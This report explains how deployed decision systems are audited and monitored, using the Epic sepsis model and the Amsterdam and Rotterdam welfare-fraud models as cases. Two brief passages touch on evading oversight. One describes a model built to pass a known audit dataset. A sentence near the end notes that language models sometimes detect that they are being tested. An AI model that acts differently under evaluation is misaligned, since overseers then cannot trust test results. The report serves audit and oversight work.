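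**Version records** are the simplest remedy. The organisation logs the model version, settings and system prompt behind each decision, and keeps a hash of the model file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). This takes little work, but the auditor has to trust whoever keeps the log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list independent proof of a model's version as an open problem.

Statistical comparison lets an outsider check whether a service is running the model it claims to. The auditor sends the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the answers differ by more than chance. Small changes are hard to detect this way. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a cheaper, compressed version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.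 The probabilities the model assigns to words gave a stronger signal, but not every provider supplies them, and they vary slightly between computers.

Comparisons can also lead an auditor to wrongly accuse an honest provider. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding assistants, whose providers may legitimately change settings or system prompts. They ran one model honestly in nine configurations and applied six existing tests. When they switched off step-by-step reasoning, three of the tests rejected the honest service every time. Some permitted configuration changes altered the model's behaviour more than changes to its weights did. More testing can make false accusations more likely, because it makes harmless differences easier to detect.

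Their own method starts from a list of permitted configurations and rejects the provider's claim only if none of them can explain all the evidence. For that model, it reduced false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. The method needs an agreed list and reliable samples of the real model's behaviour, and it checks only whether the right model is running. If a permitted system prompt changes the behaviour substantially, the auditor still has to test that configuration.

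**Cryptographic proofs** offer more certainty. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer whose model helps decide claims. The insurer publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model. For each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the committed model produced the result. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the model.

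Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one can be slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a figure of close to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Speeds vary greatly between systems, though. The same survey lists a company, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of this kind, and judged such proofs too expensive for the largest models. Many systems that score applicants or patients are much smaller, so proofs for them should take less computation.

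Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. A protected area of the chip certifies which software and model are running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a server's total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. This approach requires the provider to adopt the hardware and the auditor to trust its manufacturer.

Version records are the practical starting point for most audits, because an auditor needs to know which configuration to test before choosing any of the more demanding checks.

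### Unannounced samples, real decisions and independent data

An organisation may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Auditors can reduce this risk by taking samples without warning, and Chiodo argues for sampling models this way. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that random samples do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors therefore also need tests that look for failures that have not yet happened.

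Logs of real decisions show how the system treated people under its actual settings. The auditor should choose which records to examine, because an organisation that selects them can leave out cases that reflect badly on it.

Independent data matters because a provider that knows the test questions can build a model to pass them. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could score over 99% on a known audit dataset and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A cryptographic proof of identity would not have exposed the problem, because the audited model was the one in use. Of the nine published certification methods they reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable. They recommend fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data. Such data can be slow to collect. For example, an auditor of a tool like COMPAS might have to wait two years to learn who reoffended.

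### Legal routes to data, and the obstacles

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data without depending on a company's goodwill. *Addressing the regulatory gap* reported in 2024 that vetted researchers could obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines under the Act, but that the EU AI Act gave researchers and civil society no equivalent right, even for high-risk systems. A researcher could therefore have a legal route to data about video recommendations but not to data about a hiring tool. The paper called for similar access under the AI Act, and for the Digital Services Act to extend access to campaign groups and investigative journalists.

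Trade secrecy limits what auditors can demand. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but explicitly does not require them to reveal trade secrets. The Digital Services Act requires that its mandatory audits protect confidential information. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors access without leaks. A company could let them run analyses remotely without copying the model, or have them work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could also penalize disclosure, as they do in financial auditing.

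These safeguards do not settle what auditors may publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about what to remove would be political and commercial.

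Privacy is a harder problem because fairness audits often need the most sensitive records, such as people's race or health. The General Data Protection Regulation requires data processing, including for audits, to be necessary and proportionate, so an auditor may have to justify each category of data. An organisation that never recorded people's race also cannot supply it.

A company's terms of service can also obstruct outsiders who have no legal right to its data. Automated queries and fake accounts, two of the methods that Sandvig and colleagues proposed for investigating platforms, can violate those terms. The company may then close the accounts or threaten legal action, so even an audit that needed no permission to begin can lose its data source partway through.

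## Monitoring between audits

An audit covers a fixed period, but the system goes on making decisions afterwards. Monitoring can show whether the auditor's findings still hold, but many organisations have no plan for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

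### Why a passed audit goes out of date

The people or data a system handles can change. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more cancer patients. A hospital that opened a cancer centre might therefore find its alerts less reliable, even though its software had not changed.

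The relation between inputs and outcomes can change too. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms change as it mutates or as people receive partially effective vaccines. A model that learned the old symptoms would then misjudge new patients. The term "drift" covers both this kind of change and a change in inputs.

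People also find new uses for a system. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and soon withdrew because users got it to post offensive messages. Software updates can also replace the version the auditor examined. In 2022 Epic Systems, which developed the sepsis model, released a second version that used a different kind of model.

Predictions can alter the outcomes they predict. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is, because researchers often identify sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert that prompts those orders can make the patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case.

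### Monitoring as a statistical problem

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as continuous monitoring of constraints. A constraint is a property the system should have, such as a gap in error rates that stays below a set limit. The monitor uses incoming records to estimate the risk that the system is violating the constraint, and people intervene when that risk is too high.

A hospital might require that the share of cases its model misses be at most 5 percentage points higher for women than for men. One month the measured gap is 7 points, with a margin of error of 4 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be between 3 and 11 points. The hospital has good evidence of a gap, but it cannot yet be confident that the gap exceeds the limit.

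This approach works only if someone can define the constraint precisely. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulations already define some measures of fairness, while much work on safety relies on recognising unsafe behaviour when it appears. A monitoring tool called AVOIR produced results that supported both sides' claims in the COMPAS dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues propose a research agenda and have not tested a complete monitoring system on a live service.

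Repeated statistical checks on a deployed system produce false alarms. If a hospital runs a test at the 5% level every week, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Over 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Testing several measures or groups raises it further.

The other problem is that real deterioration can take a long time to detect. Suppose an audit found that a model caught 80% of true cases, a measure called sensitivity, and the hospital wants to know if this falls to 70%. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The number of true cases it needs is roughly:

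n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

Only patients who have the condition count towards this total. If they make up 5% of records, the hospital needs about 2,740 records, which would take about 27 weeks to collect at 100 patients a week. Over that time the model would miss about 14 more cases than at its old sensitivity. Checking a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take ten times as long, assuming the condition is equally common in that group.

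### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A simple way to limit false alarms is to divide the 5% allowance among the 52 tests, leaving each with about 0.1%. But this makes real problems harder to detect, and the hospital has to decide in advance how many tests to run. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a sequential test that lets the hospital check as often as it likes. With invented figures, it works as follows:

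1. **Set the limits.** The hospital decides what counts as an error, how much deterioration it will tolerate and what chance of a false alarm it will accept. Here it tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.
2. **Measure the starting point.** On a sample of cases with known outcomes from before launch, the model is wrong 10% of the time. Because the sample is limited, the hospital calculates an upper confidence bound, a cautious estimate of how high the true error rate could be. If this is 12.5%, adding the tolerance puts the alarm line at 17.5%.
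3. **Update the evidence.** As each new outcome arrives, the hospital recalculates the average error rate since launch. It also calculates a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of how low the true rate could be.
4. **Compare the two.** After 400 cases the error rate is 21% and its lower bound is 15%, so monitoring continues. After 900 cases the rate is 22% and the lower bound is 18%, which is above the line, so the hospital raises an alarm.

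The hospital can safely check repeatedly because the lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that has a high probability of being correct at every sample size at once. The 5% allowance therefore covers the whole monitoring period, however often the hospital checks. An ordinary confidence bound is reliable only at a single sample size chosen in advance. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, ordinary bounds soon exceeded their permitted false alarm rate under continuous checking, while the confidence sequence stayed within it.

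The test also raises no alarm over harmless changes. The researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits, then altered the images in several ways. Shifting the digits looked like the mildest change to the human eye, but it was the only one that consistently pushed the error rate past the limit. An alarm triggered by any change in the images would also have gone off for the harmless alterations.

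Averaging over the whole period can hide a recent problem. If the error rate of the model in the example was 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumped to 30%, the average would take another 600 cases to reach the alarm line, and the lower bound would take longer.

The hospital could instead start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. But this weakens the protection against false alarms. At the 5% level, it guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 steps, so the hospital would need a much stricter level. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which on average detects a change sooner when the harm is greater.

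### Late and missing outcomes

Sequential tests of this kind need true outcomes, which may arrive late or not at all. An employer, for instance, never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

Inputs are available immediately, so organisations often monitor them instead of outcomes. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing for changes in the data first and then checking whether performance has suffered. But input tests can miss harmful drift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift in a mental health classifier with 22 input features. Tests on the most important features did not detect it. Another input measure raised occasional alerts, but it also did so before the drift began, and the alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift. A monitor with immediate access to true outcomes detected the problem soon after performance began to fall. When outcomes were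 delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health, the monitor never raised an alarm during the simulation.

Auditors can substitute a proxy for the missing outcome. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day result. They warn that proxies can be inaccurate and may become less reliable over time. The audit of the hospital risk algorithm showed that a proxy such as cost can also hide the bias an auditor is looking for.

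Some methods estimate a model's errors from its uncertainty or from disagreement between models. One, described in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, but its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied between runs.

A safer option is to obtain a few true outcomes and use them to correct the proxy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in this way. A second model predicts the outcomes of unchecked cases. The monitor compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes in a small checked sample and adjusts the estimated error rate accordingly. Poor predictions delay the alarm but do not invalidate the test, provided the checked cases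 are representative of the rest.

In the image recognition experiment, each step supplied one checked case and 15 unchecked ones. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the original test at about step 800, while a method that used no true outcomes never raised one. The gain was modest, and the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which a hospital might find too high. For many organisations, the most useful measure may be to pay experts to check a small random sample every week.

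### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why hospitals need to check a tool on their own patients. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

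The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The website Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. At these rates, the model would catch about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases in every 1,000 stays and raise false alarms for about 160 other patients.

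Part of the disagreement was about the proxy for sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, also from IHPI, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, so some of the model's warnings may have given them no new information.

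The Michigan study shows that a developer's figures may not apply to a particular hospital. It does not show that the model had deteriorated, because it did not follow performance over time. For results elsewhere, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had fixed coefficients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the version released in November 2022 trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the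 old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alerts, at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but most of its alerts were still false. At the same threshold, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

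The alerts may also have inflated the results by prompting the orders that researchers use to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly since the hospitals adopted the new version. This offers some reassurance, but the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts, which may have influenced the earlier rates.

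By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### What gets in the way of monitoring

Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined why monitoring is difficult in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). They held three workshops with government and outside experts, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six categories. The table illustrates these categories with a hospital's sepsis alerts.

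| Category | Main question | Example for sepsis alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of sepsis cases it catches |
| Operational | Does the service run reliably? | Interruptions in the flow of patient data |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to people? | How often nurses dismiss alerts |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse the system? | Attempts to tamper with records |
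| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Whether required checks take place |
| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects does the system have? | Changes in antibiotic use across a region |

Some of the barriers are technical. Organisations often lack reliable outcome data to compare predictions with, and their logs may be scattered across several systems. Few trusted standards exist for monitoring methods, and different uses need different measures. Vendors can add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them. Privacy law may also prevent a deployer from sending the provider the records that would reveal a fault.

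Other barriers are about money and incentives. Monitoring requires computing power and skilled staff, and some vendors see little reason to build it in unless customers will pay for it. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents that make them look bad. User feedback is difficult to rely on too because, as one participant pointed out, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

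Rao and colleagues focused on generative AI, although they consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning systems. They drew on workshop comments and excerpts from papers, which identify barriers but do not measure how common they are. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected them.

### Who must act on an alarm, and by when

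One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track drift, and the organisations using the tool, which check that it is safe in clinical practice. The same division makes sense for responding to alarms, with the organisation using the tool applying any temporary fix and the developer repairing the model.

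*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends deciding at deployment who will handle anomalies and how staff should escalate them. In a hospital example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assigns senior clinicians and safety teams to review the monitoring signals every week or month, with extra reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates. The reviewers have to work out whether a problem comes from drift, a confusing interface, or overworked or poorly trained staff, since retraining the model would fix only some of these.

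A review schedule does not limit how long a faulty system can keep running, so the organisation also needs deadlines for action, based on how quickly harm builds up. In the earlier example, the hospital sees about five true cases a week, and the fall in sensitivity means it misses one extra case every two weeks. If the hospital takes two months to respond, it will miss about four more patients, on top of those it missed before the alarm. If a broken data feed stopped all alerts, the model would miss about four more patients every week.

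The hospital could therefore require a named clinician to check the data feed on the day of an alarm and decide whether to keep the system running, restrict it or switch it off. Its contract could set a deadline for the provider to explain the fault and propose a correction, in addition to any monitoring duties the law imposes. If the provider misses the deadline, the hospital should suspend the system unless a senior clinician gives written reasons for keeping it on. The next auditor can then compare the date of each alarm with the date someone acted on it.

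## How assessing a new system differs from assessing one already in use

Assessing a system before it is used draws on different evidence from auditing one already in use, and it leaves the organisation with different options if the findings are bad. For example, a hospital that monitors its sepsis alerts can give an auditor years of records, but a hospital choosing its first alert system has none, so whoever assesses that system has to predict how it will affect patients.

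| Point of comparison | New system | System already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Design documents, tests, small trials | Records of real decisions, with gaps |
| Freedom to change the design | Wide, including dropping the idea | Narrow, because other work depends on it |
| Documentation | Recent, but often unfinished | Often outdated or lost |
| Cost of stopping | Mostly money already spent | Disruption, and the need for a replacement |
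| Who can describe the effects | People who expect to be affected | People it has affected, and staff who use it |

Before launch, an assessor can inspect the model's inputs and test it on stored data. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that such tests usually examine the model alone, whereas the finished service may connect several models to data feeds and other automated systems. Some faults appear only when all the parts run together. An auditor of a system in use can trace real decisions through all of these parts, if they were recorded.

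A system's design is easiest to change before anyone relies on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that while Amsterdam was building a model to select welfare applications for investigation, the city dropped age and some other inputs after an advisory council objected. Organisations can also change a system after launch, but the changes may not be enough. Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the variables in its own welfare model four times before giving up on it. The law may put little pressure on organisations to fix systems already in use, since some rules exempt older systems.

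Documentation should be better for a new system because its builders are still there to explain it. But Verma and colleagues note that developers often treat record-keeping as optional, especially when they work on several projects at once. Even Amsterdam, which documented its model unusually well, could not reproduce the split between its training and test data, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

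With older systems, the people who made the choices may have left, and no one else may know their reasons. Rotterdam's model used numerical codes for 265 languages. Many welfare recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not know what this meant. The trade union federation FNV (2021) wrote that the city's auditors had found no documentation describing how the model worked.

Stopping a project before launch wastes what the organisation has spent, which in Amsterdam was roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Stopping a system already in use also means finding another way to do its work. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit), gives the example of the national benefits office, which from 2013 used a risk model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The office stopped in July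 2020 because the model broke privacy law, and then needed more people to do the checking. Organisations can still shut down systems they depend on. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, that the town of Nissewaard had abandoned a welfare-fraud tool after the research organisation TNO found that it gave different results for the same input.

People can object to the whole idea of a new system, but they can only guess at its effects. When a system is already in use, people affected by it can describe what happened to them, if they know the system played a part. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city audit office Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that residents could not properly see how an algorithm had contributed to the decision to call them in for a new check.

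### Predicting the effects of a new system

An impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a system will affect, what could go wrong and how the organisation will reduce the risk. For a welfare-fraud model, the assessor would ask what happens to honest applicants whom the model flags, how often it is likely to flag them, and which groups it would wrongly flag most often. The Dutch government offers a version that covers human rights, but in 2022 it told the lower house of parliament that using it was voluntary.

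This method works best on faults visible in the design. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that Rotterdam could have identified its model's biases before launch, without outcome data, by examining the categories it used against the history of Dutch welfare policy. Estimating how many people the biases would harm is much harder from the design alone.

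In a trial run, the organisation applies the system to real cases without acting on the output. Staff can check whether the output is right, and errors harm nobody. But the trial cannot show how caseworkers will respond to a risk score, or whether applicants will change what they write on the form.

A limited pilot, in which the system affects a small number of people for a set period, is the closest an assessor can get to ordinary use, but with so few people, only the largest problems show up. Suppose a pilot covers 1,600 applicants, of whom 160 belong to a minority group. If the system wrongly flags 18% of that group and 14% of everyone else, the margin of error on the 4-point gap is about 6 points either way, so the pilot could easily miss it. Staff may also check the output more carefully during a pilot, when managers are watching, than they will in the system's third year.

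All three methods infer future behaviour from something else, and drift can make even a good forecast out of date. The system may also behave differently under test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company had engineered them to. Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested without being designed to, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

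### What the records of an older system leave out

A system in use produces real outcomes, but its own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. The lender never learns whether the other 400 would have repaid.

An auditor might want to know what share of creditworthy applicants the lender turned away, but the lender's records don't show how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. If 100 would have repaid, the share is 100 out of 640, or 16%. If 300 would have repaid, it is 300 out of 840, or 36%.

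The missing outcomes also distort any model trained on these records. Suppose loan officers approved only those low-income applicants who said a relative would help with the payments, but did not record that reason. If 2 of the 40 they approved defaulted, a model trained on the records would estimate that people on low incomes default 5% of the time, half the overall rate, and might approve many who have no such help.

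The lender can estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by approving a few of them at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 30 repay, then about 300 of the 400 would probably have repaid, give or take 50. The lender bears the losses on the 10 loans that default. In fraud detection, outcomes are missing for the people judged low-risk rather than high-risk, because investigators learn the truth only about people they investigate. The equivalent remedy is to investigate some people at random. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling for systems that profile people in this way.

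Older systems also often lack a record of how decisions went before they were introduced, and it may be too late to collect that evidence once an organisation has switched over. An auditor may find that a model wrongly flags more women than men without being able to say whether the caseworkers it replaced were any better. Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older ways of working.

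### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first reading of welfare applications. At the time, caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

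The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group. The first model failed, wrongly flagging 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. As with COMPAS, another criterion gave the opposite result, with 39.6% of flags on Dutch applicants being wrong, against 33.3% of flags on non-Dutch applicants. The city rejected that criterion because it reflected the efficiency of the model's predictions more than the burden on vulnerable groups.

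A trial run on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 revealed these problems. Investigators rechecked the cases the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers, who showed the opposite bias and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

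The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and they did the opposite among cases not worth investigating. In tests, this almost removed the nationality gap, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at, had widened.

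Deloitte and the city's Personal Data Commission approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients, wanted it stopped. In March 2022, the council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that using an algorithm on everyone was therefore disproportionate.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal.

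Published accounts disagree about whether the pilot properly compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Municipality of Amsterdam's public algorithm register described enforcement staff checking the model's labels, which would not by itself show what caseworkers would have chosen.

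The responsible city official ended the pilot in November 2023. Caseworkers resumed the selection, though the city had measured their bias and not corrected it. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

### Rotterdam's risk model

Rotterdam had no such pilot to learn from when outsiders began examining its model. The city had built it with the consulting firm Accenture and started using it in 2017. The model drew on 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year officials investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. The code included a script to test whether some groups were over-represented among the high scorers, but Rotterdam confirmed it had not used the script.

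Rekenkamer Rotterdam examined the model in 2021. The audit office could not trace how the city had settled ethical questions, and it warned that an input standing in for low literacy could bias the results. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations and suspended the model in mid-2021. It later said its own assessments had found bias it could not eliminate. Van Schie and colleagues date the shutdown to 2023 and link it to the Lighthouse Reports investigation, but Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to 2021, two years before it published that investigation.

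That investigation took nearly two years to obtain the model, its code and related documents. Rotterdam withheld the training data on privacy grounds, then accidentally included it in a web file. The journalists copied the data, changed one characteristic for everybody in it and compared the scores. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor put about 2.2 times as many people in the high-risk group as setting it to good. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man's to be flagged.

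The journalists did not have the outcomes of past investigations, so these tests show whom the model selected but not which selections were wrong, and the journalists could not compare error rates as Amsterdam had. They also had only the version of the model from 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and about 70% of that version's variables matched those of 2017 and 2018, so people flagged in the early years may have faced a somewhat different model.

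The training data showed the effects of selective labels. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients the city picked at random. Many of the cases came from tip-offs and from campaigns aimed at particular groups. Only 52 of the records were for people under 27, when there should have been about 880, even though age was the most important input and being young raised a person's score. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2* similarly criticizes the city for using data only on people it had already re-examined.

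Overall, the model was 50% better at finding violations than random selection. Given the 21% figure, that suggests about 32 violations per 100 investigations instead of 21. The other 68 people would have gone through an investigation that found no violation.

Amsterdam found its model's faults within one pilot because it had decided beforehand what to measure. Rotterdam used its model for about four years, and afterwards nobody outside the city could work out how often it had been wrong about each group. But Amsterdam's method also had a drawback, since some people in its pilot faced real investigations.

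### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, looked at a broader range of systems. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), its summary in English, explains that the court chose algorithms with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. All nine had to be in use, so the court left out pilots and abandoned systems.

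The Court judged them against a framework it had published the year before, which covers four areas:

- **Governance:** whether the organisation has defined responsibilities, weighed the risks, monitored performance and made agreements with suppliers.
- **Model and data:** whether it checks for errors and bias.
- **Privacy:** whether it has assessed the risks and collects only the data it needs.
- **IT management:** whether it controls access, tests changes and keeps backups.

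A fifth perspective, ethics, runs through the other four. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. One matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, one sends local councils data for checking welfare payments, and one helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. Of the six that failed, those used for housing benefit, state pensions and coronavirus support for businesses fell short mainly on IT management, because the organisations could not show that only the right staff had access.

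The other three each had several faults. The police did not check their crime prediction system for bias. The migration directorate had outsourced work on its search tool for finding out whether a person is already registered, without recording who was responsible for what. The National Office for Identity Data had done the same with software that assesses passport photographs, and could not verify that the software still worked as intended.

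The Court deliberately picked risky systems, so six failures out of nine do not mean that two-thirds of government algorithms would fail. It also examined whether organisations had controls but did not itself measure how the algorithms treated different groups. Where nobody had checked for bias, the Court could say only that it could not rule it out.

The responsible minister promised to work with the organisations on the faults. *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports on a wider survey that the Court published in October 2024. The government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, had not properly assessed the dangers of about half, and had listed just 5% in its public register. The survey covered a different set of systems, so it does not show whether the original nine improved.

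Local follow-ups found similar gaps. In 2024 Rotterdam's audit office identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu, when the city's register listed a total of 20 algorithms. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) concluded that staff did not always follow Utrecht's rules for algorithms.

### Is it always better to assess early?

Early assessment is most clearly justified when it can find a fault before anyone is harmed. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OXREC to estimate how likely suspects and convicted people were to reoffend. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the formulas for the two groups had been swapped since 2018, and that the system relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik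 door reclassering* (2026) estimates that these faults made the risk assessment wrong in about a quarter of recommendations, while DutchNews.nl gives a figure of 20%. Judges used the recommendations when sentencing and deciding on early release. Running a few known cases through the formulas in 2018 could have exposed the swap, but it lasted until inspectors reported it in 2026.

Verma and colleagues add that auditing a system only after launch can leave people exposed to harm while the organisation arranges a remedy. Assessing it before launch also gives elected politicians a chance to decide whether they want it. Wieringa (2023), in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, studied a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud and found that political accountability before launch was vital but precarious. Amsterdam's council members heard about Smart Check only in the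 month the pilot was due to start, after years of work on the system.

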